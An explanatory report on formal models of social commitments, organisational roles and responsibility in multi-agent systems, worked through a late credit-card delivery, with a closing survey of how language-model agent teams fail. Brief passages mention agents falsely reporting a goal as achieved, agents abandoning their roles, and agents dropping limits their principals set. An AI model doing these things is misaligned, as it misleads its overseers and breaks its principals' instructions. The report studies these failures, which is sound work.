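# Formal models of roles, commitments and responsibility in multi-agent systems, and their use in tracing failures

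## The question of who failed in a system of many agents

A multi-agent system has two or more agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. An agent is anything that chooses its own actions, whether a program, a person or an organisation. Researchers have written formal models of what agents owe one another. These models define promises, positions in an organisation, duties to explain and several kinds of responsibility precisely enough for a program to reason with them. One use for the models is tracing a failure, which means working out from the record of a run which agent failed to meet which obligation.

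Computer scientists have never fully agreed on what counts as an agent. *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) acknowledges this and offers a working definition for software: a computer system, situated in some environment, that can act flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. Autonomy is the weaker requirement. Even a thermostat meets it, because it acts without direct intervention and controls its own internal state. A flexible system must also respond to changes in time, take the initiative, and interact with people and other agents where that helps. The paper also lists four features of a multi-agent system: each agent has incomplete information or abilities, nobody controls the whole system, the data are decentralised, and the agents compute asynchronously. The first two alone make a failure hard to investigate, because no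 participant saw everything or was in charge of everything.

In the 1990s the internet was the obvious place for such systems, since agents with different owners could appear and vanish there without warning. *Kasbah*, by Chavez and Maes, described an early example from the MIT Media Lab, a web marketplace where users created agents to buy and sell for them. The owner of a selling agent set a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a date to sell by. The agent then approached buyers and lowered its price as the date drew near. The marketplace was designed to accept any agent that followed its protocol, but the prototype ran only the designers' own agents.

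*A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, describes a six-hour trial on 30 October 1996 in which about 200 people used a revised version of the marketplace to trade mugs, cameras and chocolates for play money. When two agents struck a deal, a pager message sent each owner to a transaction centre to make the exchange. The organisers expected some owners to come late or not at all, so they stocked the centre with spare goods and money. When only one owner was there, they completed the deal themselves, so nobody had to work out who had failed to keep it.

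Many of today's systems consist of language-model agents, programs that use a large language model to plan a step, act through software tools, observe the result and repeat. *Agent team* (Rijo 2026) describes groups of these agents that divide a single goal among themselves. Each agent picks its next task from a shared list and can message any other directly, and in most teams one agent leads. Sixteen agents running Anthropic's model Claude built a 100,000-line C compiler. A coding team like this typically has one owner and one goal, unlike Kasbah's agents, which had separate owners with opposed interests.

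In practice, organisations rarely set out to make several agents coordinate, with coding the main exception, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with Australian industry in mid-2026. In customer-facing systems, one agent often hands a query to another, so only one is active at a time. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) called true multi-agent systems "still in their infancy". Anthropic's agents cooperated well when one could treat another as a tool with defined inputs and outputs, but struggled when they interacted as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. It is also least obvious among such peers which agent should have done what.

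### What a trace leaves out

A trace is the time-ordered record of messages and actions in one run of a system. Kasbah's agents kept a simple trace, in which an entry might record that the agent had offered its item to Agent 3 for 100 and that Agent 3 had refused.

If Agent 3 had accepted instead, whether an owner could still back out would have depended on the marketplace's rules. In the prototype, an owner could insist on approving a deal before it became final. In the October experiment, an offer bound the agent that made it, and a "yes" bound the agent that gave it. The two logs could still match word for word, because they would record the offers and replies but not the rules.

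Another gap is that even a complete trace doesn't record omissions, because it lists only events that happened. If an agent never makes a delivery, an investigator can notice this only by knowing from another source that the agent had a duty to make it, and by when.

Better records do not resolve every difficulty. Reid and colleagues observe that assigning an outcome to its cause is largely a matter of record keeping when there is only one agent. With several agents, investigators may have to reconstruct the chain of actions afterwards, and some outcomes have no single point of failure because they arise from the interaction. An investigator could then have a complete trace and a record of every agent's duties, and still find that most of the agents did what they had undertaken to do.

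### Five questions in one

"Who is responsible?" can mean five things: who had the duty, who caused the outcome, who could have prevented it, who must explain it, and who deserves blame or must pay. These are often different agents.

Forward-looking responsibility is the duty to see to a task, fixed before anyone knows the outcome. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Responsibility* calls it prospective and gives the example of a doctor who is responsible for prescribing the right drugs and a patient who is responsible for taking them correctly. *Responsibility beyond Control* (Van de Poel and Sand, 2023) uses the philosopher Robert Goodin's account of what "seeing to it" involves. The agent must satisfy itself that some process will bring about the result, check from time to time that the process still works, and step in when it no longer seems likely to succeed. The agent need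 not do the work itself.

On this account, a result can come about by luck without the agent having seen to it, or fail to come about even though the agent did everything required. In an example from van de Poel and Sand, the director of a bus company must see to it that the company hires qualified drivers, buys safe vehicles and maintains them. If a storm then causes an accident, passengers are harmed even though the director has fully discharged the responsibility. A bad outcome is therefore a reason to examine the duty-holder's conduct, but by itself it is weak evidence of negligence.

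Backward-looking responsibility links an agent to an outcome that has happened. For van de Poel and Sand, it differs from forward-looking responsibility in that the person judging treats the outcome as settled, even if it lies in an imagined future. A planner can therefore ask who would be responsible for an outcome that has not happened yet. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) presents a method for an agent to check, before it acts, whether a plan might leave it responsible for some outcome, given everything the other agents might do.

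The other four questions usually look backward, and each concerns a different link. Causation is the most basic. A faulty gasket can be responsible for a breakdown, though nobody blames a gasket, and people can also cause things without being to blame. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) repeats an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which two people meet and marry because a third passenger did not take the empty seat between them on a bus. The passenger helped cause the marriage but had no duty concerning it.

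An agent can help cause a harm without having had the power to prevent it. In a case that van de Poel and Sand borrow from the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson, three people, unaware of one another, each pour a dose of a substance into a lake, and two doses are enough to poison it. Given what the other two did, none of the three could have saved the lake by holding back. Yet it seems wrong to say that none of them is responsible, and van de Poel and Sand would hold all three equally responsible. An agent may also have had a way to prevent the harm but no means of knowing it. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) therefore divides backward responsibility into a causal and a strategic part. The causal part identifies the players who brought the outcome about, perhaps unknowingly, and the strategic part takes account of what the players knew as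 the game went on.

Accountability is at its core a duty to explain, and much less than proof of fault is enough to create that duty. If one person suddenly slaps another in mid-conversation, the victim may fairly ask why. According to van de Poel and Sand, a reasonable suspicion that the person controlled the slap is enough. If it turns out that a seizure caused the slap, the person is not to blame, but the victim was still right to ask.

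On almost every theory, blame requires at least some control over what happened. Some philosophers hold that only a blameworthy agent can owe a remedy, while others think that having caused the harm is sometimes enough. For example, a person who injures someone with a slap during a seizure should presumably still call a doctor afterwards, even though they couldn't control the slap.

Researchers use these words differently. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* defines backward-looking responsibility as being "held accountable" for something that occurred, which combines the link to the outcome with the duty to answer for it. Cranefield and Oren start instead from a causal link between an agent's behaviour and the failure of a task. They separate the descriptive question of who caused a failure from the evaluative question of who should bear the consequences, and add that an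 agent may be causally responsible without being blameworthy. The meaning of "forward" also varies. In Baier and colleagues' work, a group's forward responsibility depends on all the ways a game could go, and the group can have it without being assigned a task. In this report, forward-looking responsibility always means a duty.

Responsibility for a failure is hardest to assign when many agents each contributed a little, and it may be impossible to say which of them is responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. A milder version can arise with only a few agents.

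### The credit-card case

*Diagnosing Commitments* (Kafalı and Torroni, 2011) works through a small failure with four parties. A client requests a credit card from a bank, a printing office prints the card, and a courier carries it to the client.

The bank has promised the client that the card will arrive within seven days of the request. The office has promised the bank to print the card within three days of the bank confirming the request, and the courier has promised the bank to deliver it within three days of printing. The office and the courier answer to the bank, so only the bank has an obligation to the client.

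Kafalı and Torroni follow events up to day 9, when the card has still not arrived. Suppose it arrives on day 10.

| Day | Event | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client asks the bank for a card | The bank must get it to the client by day 8 |
| 4 | The bank confirms the request to the office | The office must print by day 7 |
| 7 | The office prints the card and hands it to the courier | The office is on time; the courier must deliver by day 10 |
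| 8 | Nothing | The bank's deadline runs out |
| 9 | Still no card | The courier has one day left |
| 10 | The card arrives (the added ending) | The courier is on time; the client has the card two days late |

The trace that Kafalı and Torroni give has three entries: the request on day 1, the confirmation on day 4 and the printing on day 7. These entries show lateness only when compared with the agents' commitments, which are a separate part of the framework. The framework has five parts: the commitments, the roles (client, bank, office, courier), the agents that fill those roles, the trace, and a diagnosis procedure that can start once an agent has broken a commitment.

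Comparing the deadlines with the trace shows that something went wrong, but not yet where. The office printed the card on day 7 and, in the completed story, the courier delivered it on day 10, each on the last day allowed. Only the bank missed its deadline, and the bank neither prints nor delivers cards. It did wait three days before passing on the request, but none of the three undertakings sets a deadline for that step. The bank would have kept its promise if the courier had delivered within a day, but the courier had no obligation to deliver that quickly.

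The client has waited two days too long and wants to know whom to complain to, and whether the same agent should explain, apologise and pay. Kafalı and Torroni trace the delay to a source. Their method depends on how the three promises are connected, which depends on what one agent owes another when it makes such a promise.

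## Social commitments

A bank that promises a client a card within seven days takes on a social commitment, which is an obligation to a particular party. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) writes such a commitment as C(x, y, G, p). The debtor x commits to the creditor y that the discharge condition p will come about. G is the context group, the organisation or society in which x and y interact, and it adjudicates their disputes.

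The creditor need not be the agent that benefits. Singh's later essay *Commitments in multiagent systems* gives the example of a shipper who promises a merchant to deliver a package to a customer. The customer gets the package, but the merchant is the creditor. The courier in the credit-card case is in the shipper's position. The discharge condition is a state of the world, and whether it holds does not depend on what anyone believes. A debtor who promises to turn the sky green therefore owes something different from one who promises to make it look green to the creditor.

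In artificial intelligence, commitment originally meant an agent's private commitment to a belief or a course of action. In the 1980s, researchers studying groups of agents tried to define commitments between agents in terms of mutual beliefs and intentions. Two agents mutually believe something if each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Singh argues that commitments cannot be defined this way. Suppose Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera only to stop her from buying one elsewhere, and Alessia realizes this. They share no belief that Bianca will supply the camera, yet Alessia can still hold her to the offer. Mutual belief is also fragile. A doubt at the hundredth level of "she thinks that I think" would end it, but would not release anyone from a debt. Agents that exchange messages with unpredictable delays generally cannot reach mutual belief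 at all, because every message needs a confirmation and every confirmation needs another.

A public notion of commitment has the advantage that an outsider can apply it without knowing an agent's state of mind. If a friend promises someone a lift to the airport and does not turn up, the friend has violated the commitment, whether they forgot or had an emergency. "Public" here means only that the commitment exists between agents rather than inside one of them. The agents may still keep it secret from everyone else, including a later investigator.

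Singh also makes commitments generally revocable. In distributed databases they are irrevocable and fixed in the procedure, which he considers too limiting for agents that have to cope with changing circumstances. When commitments can be revoked, the rules for getting out of one matter as much as the conditions for satisfying it.

### Who may change a commitment

Singh lists six operations on commitments. Who may perform each one settles who is answerable afterwards.

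| Operation | Effect | Who may perform it | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Brings the commitment into being | The debtor | The debtor owes p to the creditor |
| Discharge | Satisfies the commitment | Whoever makes p true | Nobody owes anything |
| Cancel | Revokes the commitment | The debtor, within the group's policies | The debtor may have to answer for cancelling |
| Release | Ends the commitment without success or failure | The creditor or the context group | The debtor is free |
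| Delegate | Replaces the debtor | The new debtor or the context group | The new debtor owes p to the same creditor |
| Assign | Replaces the creditor | The present creditor, if authorised, or the context group | The debtor owes p to the new creditor |

Agents can usually perform five of these operations just by saying the right words in the right circumstances. Discharge is the exception, because a courier cannot deliver a card by announcing that it has done so. (An agent that owes someone an apology can discharge that commitment by speaking, but only because the apology is itself an act of speech.)

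The effect of the same words can depend on who says them. "Forget about the delivery" is a release if the bank says it to the courier, and a cancellation if the courier says it to the bank. If the client says it to the courier, it changes nothing, because the client is not the courier's creditor. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to language-model assistants in team chats, where a colleague may try to call off a promise that the assistant made to someone else.

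Delegation is the operation most open to abuse. Singh's 1999 list of those who may delegate a commitment leaves out the old debtor. This makes sense because a debtor who could delegate alone could escape any duty by naming a replacement. In the later essay, Singh speaks of debtors delegating their commitments, but he also holds that an agent becomes a debtor only through its own communications, including any earlier ones that let another agent speak for it. The two accounts agree if the replacement has consented in advance. Neither requires the creditor's consent, so a creditor could end up with a less reliable debtor unless the group has a policy against such delegations. Kafalı and Torroni (2018), in *COMODO*, distinguish replacing the debtor from subcontracting, a milder form of delegation in which the first debtor stays bound.

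### Conditional commitments and their life cycle

Most commitments in commerce bind the debtor only if something else happens first. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, write such a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), meaning that the debtor commits to bringing about the consequent if the antecedent becomes true. Like Singh's notation, this one has four places, but the antecedent replaces the context group, which the paper omits for simplicity.

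An unconditional commitment is the special case in which the antecedent is true from the start. Singh, in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, treats the conditional form as basic and gives rules for reasoning with it. One of them covers antecedents that come true in stages:

C(r ∧ s, u) ∧ r → C(s, u)

For example, a pharmacy commits to delivering medicines (u) if the customer shows a prescription (r) and pays (s). Once the customer has shown the prescription, the pharmacy is committed to delivering if the customer pays. Dropping the prescription condition in this way is safe only if it still holds when the customer pays, and a prescription might expire before then. Telang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each basic condition, once true, stays true.

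The same assumption lets them handle deadlines. "The package has arrived by 11am" is false at 9am but may still come true. If 11am passes without a package, the statement can never come true. A commitment with a deadline can therefore fail even though nothing has happened, which is how the model captures omissions that a trace does not record.

A purchase can illustrate the life cycle of a commitment. Suppose a merchant tells a customer, "If you pay for this camera by Friday, I will deliver it by the following Friday." The commitment begins as *conditional*. If the customer pays in time, it becomes *detached*, and the merchant owes the delivery. If the camera arrives in time, the commitment is *satisfied*, even if the merchant delivered before the customer paid. If the first Friday passes without payment, the commitment has *expired*. The merchant may also suspend the commitment, which makes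 it *pending* until the merchant reactivates it. If the customer releases the merchant while the commitment is in force, it is *terminated*.

The result of cancellation depends on whether the customer has paid. If the merchant withdraws on Wednesday and the customer has not paid, the commitment is terminated and the merchant owes nothing, because the customer had a claim only to a camera in exchange for money. If the customer paid on Tuesday, the same withdrawal makes the commitment *violated*, just as a missed delivery date would, because the customer has already done everything the merchant asked.

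This distinction is not always fair. A customer who sold an old camera on Tuesday because of the merchant's offer loses out when the merchant withdraws it on Wednesday, even though the merchant has violated no commitment. A group can address this with its cancellation policies. In the 1999 paper, Singh allows policies ranging from free cancellation to no cancellation, including one that lets the debtor cancel a commitment only if some other commitment has also been cancelled.

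Singh later argues that debtors should be able to cancel at will and face the consequences. If a tsunami destroys the factory and the merchant refunds the payment, a marketplace such as eBay may declare the cancellation legitimate. If the merchant cancels because someone else will pay more, the marketplace may close the merchant's account. Both cancellations come after payment, so both are violations in the life cycle of Telang and colleagues. The context group, here the marketplace, decides whether to excuse or punish the merchant.

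The life cycle also provides a test of compliance. An agent complies with a set of rules for an interaction if no run under those rules ends with a detached commitment that the agent, as debtor, has not discharged.

### Intentions, promises and obligations

A debtor does not have to intend to keep its commitment. Singh's example is an airline that sells 120 tickets for an aircraft with 100 seats. It is committed to every ticket-holder but cannot intend to board them all. If it sincerely expects at most 100 to turn up, it is not deceiving anyone. If all 120 come, the airline violates its commitments to the 20 it leaves behind, and compensates them. An investigator who looked only at the airline's plans would miss those commitments.

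A promise is an act of communication, and a commitment is the relation it normally creates. Commitments can also arise in other ways, for example when an agent takes on a role. Singh's 1999 paper discusses a driver, Andy, who damages someone's car in a car park. If Andy had borrowed the car, he might have promised to repair any damage. If he had not, the customs of his society might still commit him to paying for the repair. Or he might follow a personal principle that good people fix what they damage, though his society has no such norm. This principle does not commit him to anyone until he acts on it by taking on the repair.

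A promise can create a commitment that the debtor has no means of keeping. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies chatbots that offer to remind a user of something the next day, even though they will not run again until the user sends another message.

Obligations are the hardest to separate from commitments. Traditional deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, has an operator for what an agent ought to do, without reference to any group. Singh considers this unsuitable because what an agent ought to do depends on the group it belongs to. He defines "x ought, in group G, to bring about p" as the commitment C(x, G, G, p), where x is a member of G and may never cancel the commitment. The group appears twice because it is both the creditor and the judge of disputes. The member also cannot delegate the commitment, and the group cannot assign it to another creditor,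 but the group can make exceptions by releasing the member.

A *directed* obligation, which one agent owes to another, is closer to an ordinary commitment, and Singh accepts that an active commitment corresponds to one. He still sees four differences: agents can delegate, assign or release commitments; a commitment has a context group; obligations have a moral tone that commitments lack; and a commitment always arises from something the debtor communicated, whereas a designer can impose an obligation. The last difference fits poorly with the 1999 paper, in which agents acquire some commitments merely by belonging to a group. Treating joining the group as a communication would reconcile the two, but this would not work for someone born into a caste, one of Singh's own examples of membership without choice.

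### Must the creditor accept?

Singh holds that a debtor can create a commitment alone. Cristiano Castelfranchi, an early supporter of the idea of social commitment, set stricter conditions in 1995. As Singh reports them, the creditor must have the promised condition as a goal, both agents must know this, and the creditor must accept the commitment.

Investigators with the same trace can list different violations depending on whether they follow Singh or Castelfranchi. Suppose that, in the credit-card case, the courier sends the client an unrequested message on day 7 promising the card by day 8. The client reads it but does not reply, and the card arrives on day 10. On Singh's view, the courier kept its commitment to the bank but violated a second one to the client, who can now complain to the courier directly. On Castelfranchi's view, the courier never owed the client anything, because the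 client had not accepted the promise.

Castelfranchi worries that if a commitment did not require the creditor's acceptance, an agent could use one as a threat by "committing" to harm the creditor. Singh replies that a refusal would not stop a malicious agent anyway, and that a creditor who does not want a commitment can ignore it or release the debtor. Acceptance also does not guarantee that a commitment stays welcome. In one of Singh's examples, the president of an organisation commits to all its members to punish the treasurer for any embezzlement. Bob accepts this as a member and later becomes treasurer, so the threat of punishment now applies to him.

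Singh's main argument that commitments do not require acceptance comes from ordinary offers. A customer can receive an offer, say nothing for weeks, and then buy on its terms. The merchant was bound the whole time, although the customer never separately accepted the merchant's commitment. If commitments required acceptance, the merchant would be neither committed nor free during those weeks, a state with no clear meaning. Counting silence as acceptance does not help, because it removes the difference between a creditor who has accepted and one who has yet to respond.

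Where acceptance matters, agents can include it in the commitment's antecedent. In Singh's example, C(Alessia, Bob, C(Bob, Alessia, goods, pay), goods), Alessia commits to sending Bob the goods if he commits to paying on receipt. Once Bob makes that commitment, Alessia owes him the goods, and once she sends them, he owes her the money.

Singh's rule is easier to apply to a trace because one message from the debtor establishes the commitment. It also suits the courier's message, since the client might have relied on it by staying at home on day 8. But the rule gives odd results when the creditor never hears of the promise. In Singh's example, a professor who posts a letter offering a student an assistantship is committed as soon as the letter is posted. If the letter is lost, the professor is still committed, and avoids being held to the offer only because nobody else knows about it. Singh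 grants that requiring acceptance is reasonable in some applications.

### Commitments that nobody states

Both sides of this dispute assume that somebody says something. Singh calls a commitment *explicit* if at least one agent represents it, for instance in a message or a stored record. An *implicit* commitment has no such representation, but everyone in the group takes it for granted. His example is the commitment not to push into the queue at a bus stop. (Castelfranchi uses "implicit" differently, for the commitment of an agent that knows others expect something of it and does not object.)

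Implicit commitments are hard to trace because no message creates them. An investigator who reads the messages at the bus stop will find no promise to wait in line, and has to learn the group's customs from another source. The members may not help much, since they have never needed to put the rule into words. Discussing the rule makes it explicit, but the discussion may come only after a failure, when members have reasons to remember the custom differently. Singh conjectures that commitments become implicit as groups settle into routines, which makes the group more efficient and less flexible. If he is right, an investigator will learn less about members' duties from the messages of a long-established team than from those of a new one.

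Custom also affects the meaning of messages that agents do send. A stockbroker's price quote normally reports the last price at which the stock traded, whereas a shop's quote is an offer to sell at that price. Such offers also bind sellers for different lengths of time. Singh mentions 30 days for a business supplier and one minute for an airline ticket. As with the offers in Kasbah's logs, one cannot tell from the message alone whether its sender was bound.

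### Monitoring commitments by program

If someone does write the commitments down, a program can check them against events. In *Representation and Monitoring of Commitments and Norms using OWL*, Fornara and Colombetti built an ontology (a machine-readable vocabulary of classes and relations) for this purpose. They used OWL, a standard Semantic Web language, so that general-purpose reasoning programs could draw the conclusions. Each commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a content (the consequent) and a condition (the antecedent). It can also link to the norm that produced it.

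The content describes an action and a time interval. For an obligation, the agent must perform the action within the interval; for a prohibition, it must not. The content is undefined until events or the clock decide it, and after that it stays true or false for good. The program classes a commitment as fulfilled when the content is true, and as violated when the condition is true and the content false. It is "pending" when the condition is true and the content still undecided, which is what Telang and colleagues call detached. (Their own "pending" means suspended.)

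Missed deadlines were the hardest to handle because OWL reasoners work under an open-world assumption, so they do not infer from a missing record that an action never happened. Fornara and Colombetti therefore added a Java program that runs alongside the reasoner. At each clock tick, it enters the latest events, runs the reasoner and lists every content known to be true. If the deadline for an obligation has passed and its content is not on the list, the system infers that the debtor has violated the obligation. This works only if the record of actions is complete. If a courier delivers a parcel and nobody logs the delivery, the system will report a violation that did not occur.

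The test case is a contract for repairing a vehicle. The client must send in the vehicle within an agreed number of days, the company must repair it and report back, and the client must then pay and collect it. Each step has its own deadline. A monitor can report which of these duties are pending, fulfilled or violated at any time, and designers can run the monitor on an invented sequence of events to see what would follow. The ontology doesn't cover all of Singh's account, because it has no class for commitments that an agent has cancelled or released.

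Another restriction is an axiom that makes whoever performs the promised action a debtor of the commitment. This suits the repair contract, in which each party acts for itself, but not the credit card, because the bank promised a delivery that somebody else would make. If an engineer entered the courier as the agent that delivers the card, the reasoner would infer that the courier was also a debtor of the bank's commitment to the client. The engineer could instead describe the bank's duty as arranging a delivery, but then the bank would fulfill it by hiring a courier, however late the card came. Singh's conditions avoid this problem because it does not matter who makes them true.

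### The three commitments in the credit-card case

Kafalı and Torroni use the conditional form and count each deadline from the day the antecedent becomes true. In the ending where the card arrives on day 10, the commitments turn out as follows.

| Commitment | Detached | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| C(bank, client, requested, delivered within 7 days) | Day 1 | Day 8 | Violated |
| C(office, bank, confirmed, printed within 3 days) | Day 4 | Day 7 | Satisfied on day 7 |
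| C(courier, bank, printed, delivered within 3 days) | Day 7 | Day 10 | Satisfied on day 10 |

The delivery on day 10 satisfies the courier's commitment but not the bank's. The bank's condition, "delivered by day 8", became permanently false when day 8 ended, so the late delivery cannot undo the violation.

The bank took on subcontractors and stayed bound by its own commitment to the client. Under delegation in Singh's 1999 sense, the courier would have replaced the bank as debtor, and the client would have had to complain to the courier. The client could have released the bank, and the bank could have released the courier, but the client had no power over the courier's commitment. The notation leaves out the context group, so it does not specify who would hear the client's complaint or decide whether the bank had an excuse.

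The bank may also have had an implicit commitment to pass on requests promptly, which its three-day wait would have violated, but nothing in the trace could show that this commitment existed. The three explicit commitments came from a template that Kafalı and Torroni wrote for roles, such as "client" and "courier", before any agent filled them.

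## Roles in an organisation

A role is a position in an organisation that carries the same duties and powers whoever holds it. If the courier in the credit-card case closes down and another firm takes over the role, the new firm owes the bank delivery within three days of printing. Nobody has to renegotiate the commitment, because its debtor is the courier role and not a particular company.

In *Commitments for Business Processes*, Singh describes a role as requiring certain capabilities and commitments of its holder and offering certain authorities in return. A seller, for example, must be able to honour buyers' requests and must stand by its price quotes. Some duties are impossible without authority. *From Organisational Structure to Organisational Behaviour Formalisation*, a 2021 paper, uses separate relations for the tasks a role is responsible for and the tasks it is authorised to do.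 A program can therefore list every task for which a role has responsibility but no authorisation.

Singh's 1999 paper defines a power as a commitment by the group:

Power(x, y, r) = C(G, x, G, request(x, G, r) ⇒ perform(G, r))

Here r is an operation on some commitment in which y is the debtor or the creditor. The group G commits to x that it will perform r whenever x asks. On this definition, a manager who gives an employee a task is asking the firm to create a commitment for the employee, which the firm has promised to do. If the employee ignores the task, either the employee violated a commitment, or the firm failed to back the manager and the employee never had one.

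### Spheres of commitment and flow down

Singh calls a group, together with its roles and their commitments, a *sphere of commitment*. The group has a name and counts as an agent, so it can make commitments to others and receive commitments from them. It remains the same group when its members change. Two sellers might form a joint enterprise that guarantees a price and a delivery date. A customer whose order came late could complain to the enterprise without first working out which seller was at fault.

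Agents can adopt a role, move to another one or leave the group, unless the group's rules prevent it. An agent that adopts a role takes on the role's commitments, so it can have a duty that doesn't appear in any message in the trace. An investigator then needs the role's definition and a record of who held the role and when. A new holder takes over any open duties, but it would be odd to blame the new holder for a deadline that the previous one missed.

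When a role's commitments clash with those of another role, some give way, but others bind the agent until it gives up the role or leaves the group. Singh calls this second case *flow down* and connects it with conflicts of interest. In his example, a manager may be unable to carry out the commitments of his role because one of the staff is his son. Suppose one of those commitments is to assess all staff impartially. If it flows down, being a father does not suspend it, so the manager violates it if he stays in the post and favours his son.

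The firm might have a less drastic solution, such as asking another manager to assess the son. Singh conjectures that commitments flow down more easily when they have no context group, because a group can make exceptions to its own requirements.

### Specifying an organisation in JaCaMo

JaCaMo is a programming platform for multi-agent systems, and several later models of accountability extend it. It combines Jason, a language for programming agents, with CArtAgO, a framework for the tools and resources they share, and Moise, a model of organisations. A Moise specification has three parts:

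- The structural part lists the groups and the roles in them, and how many agents may hold each role. It also sets out relations between roles, such as authority.
- The functional part breaks a shared goal into subgoals, which agents may have to reach in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives. It bundles these goals into *missions*, and an agent commits to a mission as a whole.
- The normative part contains norms, each of which obliges or permits the holder of a role to commit to a mission.

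For the credit card, a designer could define one group with the roles of bank, office and courier, and a sequence of three goals. Three norms, one for each role, would oblige the roles to commit to their own missions.

| Role | Mission | Goal, in sequence | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Handling | Request confirmed | Not stated |
| Office | Printing | Card printed | 3 days |
| Courier | Delivery | Card delivered | 3 days |

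When the system runs, the agents adopt their roles and commit to their missions. The platform then creates an obligation for each goal when its turn comes, so the office has no obligation to print until the bank has confirmed the request. If an agent misses its deadline, the platform marks its obligation as unfulfilled. In the credit-card case, the office and the courier both finish in time, so this would not happen.

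Writing the specification reveals the empty cell in the table. The office and the courier may take up to six of the bank's seven days, which leaves the bank one day to confirm the request. If the designer entered one day in that cell, the platform would flag the bank if it had not confirmed by the end of day 2, six days before the client's deadline.

Unlike a commitment, a Moise norm connects a role to a mission but does not specify a creditor. The table therefore does not show that the bank owes the card to the client, and the designer would have to record that promise separately. Agents also usually report to the platform when they have achieved a goal, so a courier could clear its obligation by reporting a delivery it had not made. Under Singh's definition, only the delivery would discharge the commitment.

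### Power, coordination and control

A hierarchy of roles raises the question of who is answerable when a subordinate fails. Royakkers, Grossi and Dignum (2006) approached it in *Organizational Structure and Responsibility* by asking what follows, in a formal logic, when one role has power over another. They went on to develop an analysis with three separate relations between roles, each of which makes a particular kind of action effective.

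| Relation | What the superior can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Delegate a task | The subordinate must do the task |
| Coordination | Inform the subordinate | The subordinate knows what the superior told it |
| Control | Monitor the subordinate | The superior finds out whether the subordinate did the task and, if not, must take it on |

An organisation can have one of these relations without the others. If a superior delegates a task to an agent over which it has no power, that agent acquires no new duty.

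The difference between power and coordination matters for blame. Power can give a subordinate a duty, but the subordinate can be blamed for neglecting it only if they know of it. Suppose the chairman of an editorial board forgets to tell a member to review some papers within a week, and the member does not review them. The member has caused the failure but is not blameworthy, because blame also requires knowing that one's conduct would lead to a violation.

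Accountability, which in this analysis means answering to the organisation for a failure, stays with the agent that had the task in the original plan when that agent delegates it. A superior who passes a task to a subordinate is still accountable if the subordinate fails, even though the subordinate caused the failure. Otherwise, superiors could escape any duty by delegating it.

The formal definition does not always give this result, because it requires an accountable agent both to have had the task in the original plan and to be blameworthy. A superior who delegated the task in good faith, without knowing that a violation would follow, is not blameworthy and so not accountable. The subordinate is not accountable either, because it acquired the duty through delegation rather than from the original plan.

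Control narrows this gap because a superior who discovers the failure has to take on the task. But a superior who never checks for failures doesn't acquire that duty, so the plan itself has to require monitoring.

None of this would have helped the client with the late card, because neither of the bank's subcontractors failed. The bank could have told the courier that the client expected the card by day 8, but that would not have obliged the courier to hurry. The bank would have needed the power to shorten the three days it had agreed with the courier.

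### Roles written as prompts

In systems of language-model agents, a role is often just a paragraph in a prompt that describes the model as, for example, the chief technology officer of a software company. Gürcan and Challenger (2026), in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, argue that a label such as "caregiver" is too abstract to guide behaviour. They recommend a structured description of the role, with fields for values, responsibilities, boundaries and commitments, but add that this is not enough without norms and institutional roles. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiments.

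A prompt of this kind influences the agent that receives it, but does not by itself give any other agent a claim on that agent. Agents that have not seen the prompt cannot know what to expect from the role. In JaCaMo, by contrast, the platform holds the specification and creates obligations from it.

The best-known evidence on how such systems fail comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. They developed a taxonomy of failures by analysing 150 traces with expert annotators, who agreed closely on the labels (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A language model then labelled the larger collection.

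The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking the work. System design accounted for 44.2% of the failures. Within that category, disobeying the task specification made up 11.8% of all failures and disobeying the role specification only 1.5%. The remaining 30.9% came from agents that repeated steps, lost the conversation history or did not recognise when to stop.

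The 1.5% could mean that agents nearly always keep to their roles, or that the role descriptions were too vague for annotators to identify breaches. One experiment by Cemri and colleagues suggests that vague roles cause more failures than the figure implies. When they rewrote the role prompts in ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by language-model agents, its success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4%.

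Agents can also drift out of the role they started in. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents, mostly about transactions. Agents abandoned their roles and mirrored their partners at rates of up to 70%, depending on the model and the subject, and at 32.8% even in advanced reasoning models. This tended to start after seven or more turns. Requiring structured responses at certain points cut the rate to 9%. These rates make it harder to believe that agents reliably keep to their roles, though they are not comparable with the 1.5%, which is a share of all failures rather than of conversations.

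Later work has mostly reused or revised the taxonomy without repeating the count. The largest follow-up, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), studied more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each agent represented a different person or organisation, called its principal, and had its own private files. Disobeying the task specification reappeared in a more specific form, in which an agent passed on a task but dropped or changed a limit its principal had set, such as a price ceiling. Some of the older failure modes, such as losing the shared conversation history, did not arise, because each agent kept its own context. The study does not establish how often failures occur, only which ones do, so it does not confirm or revise the 1.5% figure.

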